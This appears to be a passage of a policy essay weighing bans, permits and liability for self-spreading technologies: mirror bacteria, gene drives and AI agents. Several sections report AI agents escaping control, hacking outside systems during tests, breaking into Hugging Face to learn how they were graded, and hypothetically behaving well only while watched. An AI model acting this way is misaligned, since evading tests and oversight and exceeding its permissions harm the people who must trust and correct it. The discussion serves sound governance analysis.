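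Critics also point out that earlier fears about engineered organisms didn't come true. In 1974, a group of leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, partly because they feared creating new germs. The first Asilomar conference replaced the pause with safety rules in 1975, and governments relaxed the rules as the work went on without the feared epidemics. This is good evidence about ordinary bacteria with a few added genes, which immune systems and predators could still attack, but much weaker evidence about an organism that would be dangerous because it escaped both. Biologists in 1975 could also resume work with weakened strains that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. The *Science* group doubts that any safeguard for mirror bacteria would be as reliable.

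### AI agents that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues argued for a ban on making certain AI agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. They were worried about long-term planning agents, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for some results so that it learns to produce them) and which plan far ahead to collect as much reward as possible. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have a reason to take control of its supply of reward and to stop people from interfering with it.

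Testing might not reveal whether an agent is dangerous. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, a dangerous agent may take it. If it doesn't, good behaviour proves little, especially if the agent can tell that it is being tested and gains by behaving well until the test is over. The safety tests required under a release ban would therefore be either dangerous or uninformative. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should prohibit developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability, and should control the resources needed to build them. Since tests could not establish that level, regulators would estimate how much computing power it takes to produce listed dangerous abilities, and prohibit agents trained with that much or more.

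Developers have some options between dangerous tests and uninformative ones. They can test weaker agents and look for trends, or examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Both methods give some evidence, but neither yet justifies much confidence. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had written to the prime minister that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". A greater difficulty is that the category has become blurred, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on longer and longer tasks. Somebody would have to decide how far ahead a model must plan before the ban applied.

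The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants a broader prohibition. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10^22. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, but it would also prohibit research that made training more efficient, because that would let people build more capable models within the limit.

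Officials can apply MIRI's trigger before a system exists by counting chips and calculating how much training those chips could do, whereas a dangerous ability may become apparent only after training. But the limit would also prohibit many models that pose no such danger. MIRI's researchers accept this because they believe the alternative could be human extinction, so anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely will find the limit hard to justify.

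### Three bills

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed bans on making AI systems after agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests. The strictest was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued with the announcement, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release introducing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also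 cover AI that could disempower humanity.

The bill covers much more than superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that it lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the bill's "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk (2026) describes as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve.

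Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI models based on their behaviour, not their level of intelligence. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled safeguards and people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations.

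The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Despite the bill's title, a system would not have to be more intelligent than people to qualify, so a self-replicating agent that officials could not shut down might be covered if it was destructive enough. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. Mondaq does not mention a particular sentence for offenders.

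None of the three is likely to become law soon. The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. By the end of September, Khanna had shared a summary of his bill but had not introduced it.

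The British government declined to support Sobel's bill, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was considering narrower measures. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes, but members often use them to put pressure on the government.

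The pressure may have had some effect. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human control would be a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact's proposed guardrails include human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but not a ban on building anything.

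### Whether the bans catch existing systems

Schlangen's main objection to the Sanders-Casar bill is that it would outlaw AI that companies are already using. His best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which says that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. People could argue over whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification. He adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

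The sponsors come close to accepting the point. In the press release, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of people, and the new department would supervise their removal from existing systems. This suggests that the sponsors intended the bill to cover current AI.

That answer is coherent, but it changes what they have to defend. Banning a machine that nobody has built gives up only its future benefits, while banning current models would also take away tools people already use, or at least require developers to remove abilities from them. Nobody has shown that developers can reliably remove a model's ability to do AI research while leaving it good at ordinary programming. Casar's narrower bill would avoid some of these problems if it covered only AI that improves itself without people directing the work. The British definition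 could raise a similar dispute. Burnham has cited evidence that AI assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and a lawyer might argue that a model able to do this on its own could already "circumvent" the authorities.

### Why mirror bacteria are the easier case

Few companies lead in AI, and few laboratories could work towards a mirror cell, but the AI companies have much more to lose by stopping. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes each company as feeling compelled to race because its competitors are racing. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Mirror-life researchers needed no such agreement, because no rival stood to make a fortune from the first mirror bacterium. In AI, the number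 of possible makers also grows whenever a company publishes a capable model, since others can then train it further at a small fraction of the original cost.

The benefits of mirror bacteria and superintelligence differ just as much. Chemists could probably make the mirror molecules used in medicine without the bacteria, but there is no obvious substitute for a system that could do years of scientific research in months. Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence would be worth nothing to people who had lost control of it. That reply depends on how likely they think loss of control is, whereas even a modest probability of disaster is enough to justify the case against mirror bacteria, because their benefits are so small.

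Mirror bacteria are also much easier to define than self-replicating agents. A chemist can determine the handedness of a molecule, a cell either reproduces or doesn't, and nothing alive today would fall under a ban on them. AI abilities come in degrees, and the same model may be a programming assistant in one company and, with different instructions and tools, an agent that copies itself in another. A law against building agents to spread beyond anyone's control would prohibit almost nothing of value, but it would not cover a general-purpose model that could spread that way without having been built to.

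## The case for deciding release by release under permit

A general ban on releasing self-spreading agents, or on making them, would stop both a mosquito that spreads an anti-malaria gene and a computer worm written to wipe disks. Supporters of a permit system want an authority to judge each proposed release separately, using evidence the applicant gathers in stages, starting in confinement.

Regulators have already approved one self-spreading release that turned out well. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to egg. When a male that carries it mates with a female that doesn't, her eggs die, so carriers have an advantage and the bacterium can spread. Mosquitoes carrying one strain transmit dengue poorly. In 2011, after an official risk assessment, researchers released such mosquitoes in two suburbs of Cairns, Australia, and the bacterium took over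 the local populations within months. *Efficacy of Wolbachia-Infected Mosquito Deployments for the Control of Dengue* (Utarini, Indriani and colleagues, 2021) later reported a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where areas that received the mosquitoes had 77% less dengue. A ban on releasing any self-spreading organism would have prevented both releases.

*Wolbachia* was a fairly easy case, though. The bacterium occurs in nature, and it spreads only once it is fairly common in a population, so a small release tends to die out. The gene drives that researchers most want to use against malaria could spread from very few mosquitoes.

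### Malaria and the cost of delay

WHO's *World malaria report 2025* estimated that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Bed nets, drugs and vaccines have saved millions of lives, but mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides on the nets, and parasites are becoming resistant to the drugs. A gene drive could reach remote villages without anyone having to deliver it.

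*The potential of gene drives in malaria vector species to control malaria in African environments* (Hancock, North and colleagues, 2024) simulated a drive that suppresses mosquito populations in 16 areas of West Africa. The average number of malaria mosquitoes fell by 72% to 98%, depending on the area. The effect on malaria varied more, because some areas have other malaria-carrying species that the drive would not enter. Adding the drive to newer nets and vaccines prevented at least 60% more cases than the nets and vaccines alone. These results are predictions about a drive nobody has released, and the modellers included scientists from Target Malaria, the main project working to develop one.

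If a drive eventually prevented only one malaria death in ten, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths at the 2024 death toll. But waiting for permission would cause these deaths only if the drive were otherwise ready, and nobody yet has a malaria drive ready for general use. The number would also fall if better vaccines reduced the death toll in the meantime. A ban, however, would discourage funding for the research that could make a drive ready, so it could lead to more deaths even before anyone applied to release one.

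Target Malaria, a research consortium funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, planned to release sterile modified males first, then fertile males whose offspring are mostly male, and only then mosquitoes with a gene drive. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile males in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso. The team recaptured some and found that they survived less well and moved less than unmodified males, which was useful to know before designing a larger release.

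On 11 August 2025 the consortium released the second kind of mosquito in another village, Souroukoudingan, with the national biosafety agency's approval. Later that month, after a campaign against the project, the government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country and destroy its samples. The order ended the consortium's most advanced field programme, though its work continued elsewhere.

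The halt is evidence for both sides. It shows that a permit gives a useful project little protection if the public or the government turns against it. It also shows why governments should expect to lose the ability to reverse their decision when they approve something irreversible. Burkina Faso could change its mind because the approved mosquitoes carried no drive, so their modification would disappear from the wild after some generations. If they had carried a working drive, sealing the laboratory would not have affected the mosquitoes outside.

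### How a permit regime works

The European Union's Directive 2001/18, which governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, is a typical permit law. Anyone who wants to run a field trial must first assess the risks by identifying the traits that might cause harm, estimating how serious and likely each harm would be, and proposing ways to reduce it. The assessment must include indirect and delayed effects, such as a change in what a predator eats. The applicant sends it, with a technical file and a monitoring plan, to the authority in the country where the trial would be held.

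The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for more information, and the trial can't begin without its written consent. If new evidence of danger emerges, the authority can change the conditions, suspend the trial or end it. After the trial, the applicant reports the results. Under the directive's "step by step" principle, applicants may gradually loosen containment and increase the scale of release, but only if the results of earlier steps show that the next one is safe enough. Putting the organism on the market needs a separate consent, which lasts at most ten years before renewal and also requires monitoring.

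The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000), a treaty with more than 170 parties, applies a similar idea to trade. Under its main procedure, called advance informed agreement, the exporter has to notify the importing country and supply information for a risk assessment before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release. The importing country then has 270 days to approve the shipment, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. The exporter may not treat silence as consent.

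The protocol lets a country refuse an organism even when scientists are uncertain how much harm it might do, but doesn't require it to. Another country could therefore approve the same organism on the same evidence. A country where malaria kills thousands of children each year could reasonably decide differently from one where it kills nobody.

WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) describes the steps for mosquitoes. Researchers start in the laboratory and in small indoor cages, then run a confined trial, either in large outdoor cages or in a place that mosquitoes rarely leave, such as a remote island. Next, they make open releases of increasing size to test whether the mosquitoes reduce disease. After general use begins, researchers keep looking for harm and for loss of effect. The people running the programme decide at the end of each phase whether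 the evidence justifies continuing.

The option-value argument justifies waiting by what can be learned in the meantime, and a permit system can produce that learning. Unlike a ban, a phased programme gives researchers clear tests to pass at each stage, and regulators can stop the project in response to any result while stopping is still possible.

### Where the steps break down

The steps work only if each trial is small enough to contain and realistic enough to be informative. Field trials of modified maize can meet both conditions, because a farmer can destroy the crop and watch for stray seedlings. For a gene drive that spreads from low numbers, the two conditions conflict, because a trial that prevents the drive from spreading does not fully test what it would do in the wild, while one that lets it spread may already be the full release.

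Making the trial smaller does not help much. If a rare drive multiplies by about 1.8 in each generation, releasing a thousandth as many mosquitoes would delay its spread by only about 12 generations, or roughly a year for a malaria mosquito. A small release might die out by chance, but no regulator could rely on that.

A virus has already escaped from a trial of this kind. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a rabbit virus as a pest control in quarantined pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres from the mainland. The virus reached the mainland that October and spread through wild rabbits across a large area. The government approved its general release the following year, but by then a refusal could not have kept the virus off the mainland.

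Researchers can still learn a lot from cage trials. In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages as a bridge between laboratory and field* (2021), Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues reported that a drive disrupting female development eliminated caged populations within a year. This is strong evidence that the mechanism works in conditions closer to nature than a small cage. But a cage trial cannot show how a release would affect the animals that eat mosquitoes, or whether resistance would appear in a wild population millions of times larger.

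Target Malaria's earlier stages have a similar limit. Releases of mosquitoes without a drive can show how far the insects fly and whether villagers trust the researchers, but they don't test the property that makes a drive dangerous. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that its guidelines for genetically modified insects were adequate for what they covered but insufficient for gene drives.

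The later controls in a permit are weaker still, since neither monitoring nor the expiry of a ten-year consent would recall a gene drive after its release. Borders are also a problem, because the Cartagena Protocol requires advance agreement only for deliberate shipments. If a mosquito flies into the next country, the protocol requires the government where it was released to notify and consult its neighbour, but gives the neighbour no veto.

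For this kind of drive, the permit regime ends in one very large decision, based on cage experiments, models and trials of different mosquitoes. Some designs might be confined to one area, and the ordinary steps would work much better for those. But even one large decision can be better than a blanket ban, because the authority can compare deaths from malaria with the plausible ecological harm, and can refuse a drive for a trivial purpose while approving one for a grave disease. The authority would need the agreement of every country in the mosquito's range, which the present treaties do not require.

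A permit system would also need expert advisers, some of whom would have a stake in the outcome. CBD (2026), a report on a meeting of scientific advisers to the Convention on Biological Diversity, notes that one expert disclosed being an inventor on an active gene drive patent. The convention's secretariat decided that none of the disclosed interests prevented experts from participating impartially. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove some of the people who know most about the technology, but that may not reassure a public asked to accept an irreversible decision.

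### The fight over a moratorium

Governments have argued about gene drives for a decade under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main global treaty on protecting nature and the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol. In 2014 they urged one another to take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology (the engineering of new biological parts and organisms) and to approve field trials only after risk assessments. The CBD's 2016 decision *Synthetic biology* added that this request could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

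In 2018, campaigners for a moratorium got part of what they wanted. Decision 14/19 called on governments to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only on three conditions. Scientists must have carried out a sound risk assessment of the specific case. Measures must be in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate. Where appropriate, the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected must have been sought or obtained.

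The conditions amount to a permit system with a strong presumption of caution, but they are quite loose. "Sought or obtained" could allow a release after a community had refused, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide when to ask. Decisions like this carry political weight but, unlike the treaty itself, do not bind governments.

Scientists working for the convention then tried to establish what a sound assessment would involve. According to Third World Network, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, an expert group set up under a 2022 decision examined several technologies, including gene drives against disease-carrying insects and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife. In 2024 governments welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drive organisms. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) praised the guidance for letting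 assessors consider benefits to human health, including the effect on insect-borne diseases. This matters for malaria because an assessment of only the mosquito's harms would leave out the deaths that the drive might prevent.

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) took up the dispute at its congress in Abu Dhabi. IUCN's members include governments and conservation groups, and its resolutions influence policy but are not law. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*, members rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology. Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports that the moratorium lost by one vote and that the policy, which favours case-by-case evaluation, then passed with 88% support.

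The 88% makes the result look more decisive than it was. If roughly the same members took part in both votes, and each member's vote counted equally, nearly 40% of them must have supported both the moratorium and the policy. Some probably accepted the policy as better than nothing once the moratorium had failed. The moratorium also covered much more than gene drives, so a member who opposed gene drives but hoped to make frogs resistant to disease had a reason to vote against it.

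Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, who voted against the moratorium, argued that it would rule out tools that could protect people and wildlife. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) likewise welcomed the chance to continue research on serious health problems. More than 100 scientists and policy experts replied in an open letter that no robust framework existed to "guarantee" that releases would not cause ecological harm. No permit system could guarantee that, even for an ordinary beetle introduced to control a weed. But the letter's objection is stronger for gene drives than for most modified organisms, because regulators can usually correct a mistake about the others.

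Governments returned to the subject in 2026, and in August their scientific advisory meeting in Nairobi drafted a decision for the CBD's conference in Yerevan, Armenia. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) describes disputes over whether to set up another expert group and how flexible a new plan should be. The plan is meant to help poorer countries get the money, training and technology to use and assess synthetic biology. These countries have reason to want that help because a few rich countries and their companies hold most of the patents, and a country without its own specialists has to rely on the applicant's assessment.

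The operative paragraphs of that draft, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), did not mention gene drives by name. One paragraph would have reminded or urged governments to take a precautionary approach to research, environmental releases and use. The whole paragraph was in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and the words "and science-based approach" were bracketed again within it. Negotiators had agreed that anyone using the attached voluntary plan should follow the Rio version of precaution and work case by case.

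Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* stressed that delegates at the Nairobi talks had repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment, while Third World Network (2026) complained of unverified claims about benefits and pointed out that the major differences were still unresolved. Down To Earth reports that the Yerevan conference adopted two decisions in October, one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms. The draft cited the 2018 decision without proposing to replace its three conditions. Those conditions remain the convention's main instruction on releasing gene drives, unless delegates replaced them in Yerevan.

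### Permits for AI agents

No country has a permit system of this kind for AI agents, but researchers have proposed some of its parts. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents by how many actions they may take in a row without a person intervening. Osogami thinks limits on the computing power used in training miss part of the danger, because newer agents gain much of their ability from reasoning while they run. Limiting the computing power used during a run instead would be hard, since several people can run the same agent at once and one run can reuse the results of another.

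Osogami assumes that developers can identify and exclude individual actions that are harmful. A short sequence of permitted actions should then be nearly as safe as one, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions is safe when the agent has optimised it for a goal. So he would raise the limit on the number of actions gradually. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have a very low risk, regulators can infer that sequences of up to T actions have a low risk, and allow T. This resembles the European directive's gradual loosening of containment.

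Developers would have to record every action and show a good safety record at each length. They could collect this evidence much faster than biologists can. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million ends in disaster, a developer would need about three million runs without one, and a popular agent might complete that many in days. But the calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave well until a certain date, in which case three million good runs before that date would prove very little.

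An authority also could not approve one extra action at a time. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 990 approvals, or about 244 years if each took the directive's 90 days. If the authority doubled the limit each time, seven approvals would be enough and would take less than two years. But a sequence twice as long is much less like those already tested, so their safety is weaker evidence that it would be safe. The authority would also have to define human intervention, since a person who clicks "continue" every ten actions without reading anything provides little control.

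The proposal has an advantage over stepwise tests of gene drives. An operator can stop an agent after a bad result and go back to a shorter limit, as long as the agent runs only on machines the operator controls. That advantage disappears if the agent copies itself elsewhere. Copying might take only a few dozen actions, so a limit on length would need to be paired with a separate rule about replication.

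*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that could support a permit rule. Each AI system would be a registered legal object tied to at least one identified person or company responsible for it. Existing technical standards can show that an agent has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. Each system would also carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them as it ran. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes a copy that an agent has made of itself, so copies would be covered too.

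The Beijing scientists' red line requires a human's approval for every replication. A stricter rule would require an official's, but officials could not review ordinary cases one by one. A company might start 1,000 copies of an agent for an afternoon's work and then delete them. At ten minutes per copy, approving them would take an official about four weeks of full-time work. The authority would have to approve a copying plan in advance, with a maximum number of copies, a list of permitted machines and an expiry time, and let software enforce it. It could judge the plan in time because the company would have to wait for approval only once, before the first copy.

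A registry controls only the agents whose owners use it. Blycha and colleagues include a way to revoke an agent's legal authority, but revocation would not delete a copy running on a stolen server. If banks, hosting companies and employers dealt only with registered agents, the copy would struggle to earn money or rent a machine, though one careless hosting company could still give it somewhere to run.

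Open weights are harder to fit into either scheme, because once a developer has published a model, anyone can run it without registering the copy or counting its actions. The authority would have to decide before publication, as it would for a gene drive, and judge both what the model could already do and what others could later train it to do.

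## The case for relying on general law, liability and defence

A permit system would make everyone who wants to publish a capable AI model wait for an official's decision, including the many people whose models would do little harm. Some people would punish acts that are already crimes, such as breaking into computers, make companies pay for the damage they cause, and spend more on defending networks, without adding a permit system or a ban. Most of them have software in mind, and their arguments apply less well to living things.

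### Innovation without prior permission

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends this position in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He wants the default to be "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new AI capabilities. Under the opposite default, developers would have to show that a product was harmless, or get a regulator's approval, before deploying it. Thierer thinks this would lead to fewer products, higher prices and fewer jobs, and would stop people from learning through trial and error, which is how many improvements are made.

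Thierer's argument for trial and error challenges the case for waiting, which assumes that regulators can learn what they need from confined tests. But trial and error works only if people can correct the error, as a company can when it withdraws a faulty chatbot in an afternoon. With a self-spreading agent, there may be only one trial. The argument is therefore good for most AI products but much weaker for the few releases that nobody could undo.

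He also thinks that bans are futile, because many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. He prefers informal standards and constant communication between governments. But he accepts that specific uses of AI with serious risks may need precaution, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. A narrow ban on releasing destructive self-replicating software could fall under the same exception.

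### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means taking steps before harm occurs to limit the damage it does. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, whether through licences or a ban on open weights.

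They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. It would also be brittle, because a country that relied on keeping models secret would have few other defences if one leaked. And if only a few companies could offer models, a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

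Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, think unreliable models of a risk call for more caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting open models, which would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now, while governments become better able to change course. But a change of course would affect only models not yet published.

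*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) objects to extraordinary interventions, which it defines as those that respond to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs. A law against publishing capable models has at least the second feature, because it restricts developers in order to prevent other people's crimes. A law against releasing a destructive self-replicating agent would restrict the person who causes the harm, and a legislature could pass it through normal procedures. Someone could therefore accept nearly all of the paper's argument and still support a narrow release ban.

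Kapoor and Narayanan offer the US government's campaign against strong encryption as a warning. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals, so they restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows that governments can badly misjudge a technology, though they can also repeal a mistaken restriction.

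In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test graded them. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted they had neglected the dangers of developing and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now argue that policymakers should make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and that companies should invest more in controlling agents.

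Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents support their view that dangers appear gradually. The public learned about rogue agents while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is some evidence for their view, but an agent that hid its traces well would not be among the known incidents.

### What resilience involves

Most defences against self-spreading software are familiar. Patching closes known flaws. Network segmentation divides an organisation's computers into separate zones, so that a program on a hospital's reception computer cannot reach its scanners. Monitoring helps staff notice and isolate an infected machine sooner. Backups let victims restore lost data, provided the attack can't reach the backups too. After the NotPetya malware struck in 2017, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network with the help of a server in Ghana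 that survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

Response teams share warnings and coordinate repairs. The first national team in the United States was formed after the Morris worm of 1988, which a student wrote to measure the size of the internet. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, the worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, and this domestic accident led to preparation for deliberate attacks.

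These measures work best together, because a combination can stop an outbreak that no single measure would. Suppose a worm has a reproduction number (R) of 4. If patching halves the number of machines it can infect, R falls to 2 and the worm still spreads. If segmentation also halves the number it can reach, R falls to 1. If monitoring then halves the time each copy survives, R falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out.

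Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people dealt with earlier computer worms by improving defences, without restricting access to computers. Companies improved their testing and updates, and paid outsiders to report flaws. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders benefited greatly from them even though anyone could download them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues more broadly that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge, and require less sweeping measures.

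Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, however, that attackers briefly had the upper hand during the transition and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI. They admit that governments have invested little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Resilience may be better than a ban if governments pay for it, but it would be unfair to compare a ban as enforced in practice with a well-funded defence programme that does not exist.

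Resilience is also much harder to achieve in an ecosystem, because nobody can patch a wild species against a gene drive or a mirror bacterium. Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would mainly make such agents harder to build, so they are closer to restrictions on development than to defences after release.

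### The case for publishing model weights

Supporters of open weights think publication strengthens these defences. Outsiders can examine the inside of an open model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments, whereas they can only send questions to a closed one. Competition also reduces everyone's dependence on a few companies. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere, and because the developer has given up control, no company can later change the model or take it away. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

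Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is good evidence for the defensive argument. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company turned to open models because the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it. But a closed model with looser safeguards for vetted defenders might have worked as well, so the case does not show that everyone needed access to the weights.

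The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that for several years attackers have had AI that can help them deceive people, but it has not transformed their operations. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), expects defenders to need powerful AI to stop rogue agents in real time, though he warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

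The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to publish them. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic supported open models without dangerous capabilities, and that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

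Opponents point out that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, as Anthropic did when it found and banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

How well defence works depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about six months. If a closed model shows a new ability to attack networks, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download something similar. That may be enough for a software company, but not for a hospital that takes two years to replace old equipment. A publication ban could give a country more time only if foreign developers also withheld their models, and Chinese companies produce many of the best open models.

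### How liability could deter a release

Liability could deter dangerous releases without requiring anyone to ask permission, but its effect depends on which rule courts apply. Under negligence, victims must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful.

Suppose a company would earn $20 million from a release that, after every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million. A company that takes those precautions would go ahead under a negligence rule, because it would expect to pay nothing, but would hold back under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $50 million. A court could decide that the release itself was negligent, but courts usually find it easier to judge how carefully someone acted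 than whether they should have acted at all.

English law has a strict liability rule for dangerous things that escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided in the 1860s, water from a new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts held that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does, even if they were not careless. Later courts limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land and foreseeable kinds of damage, and ruled out claims for personal injury.

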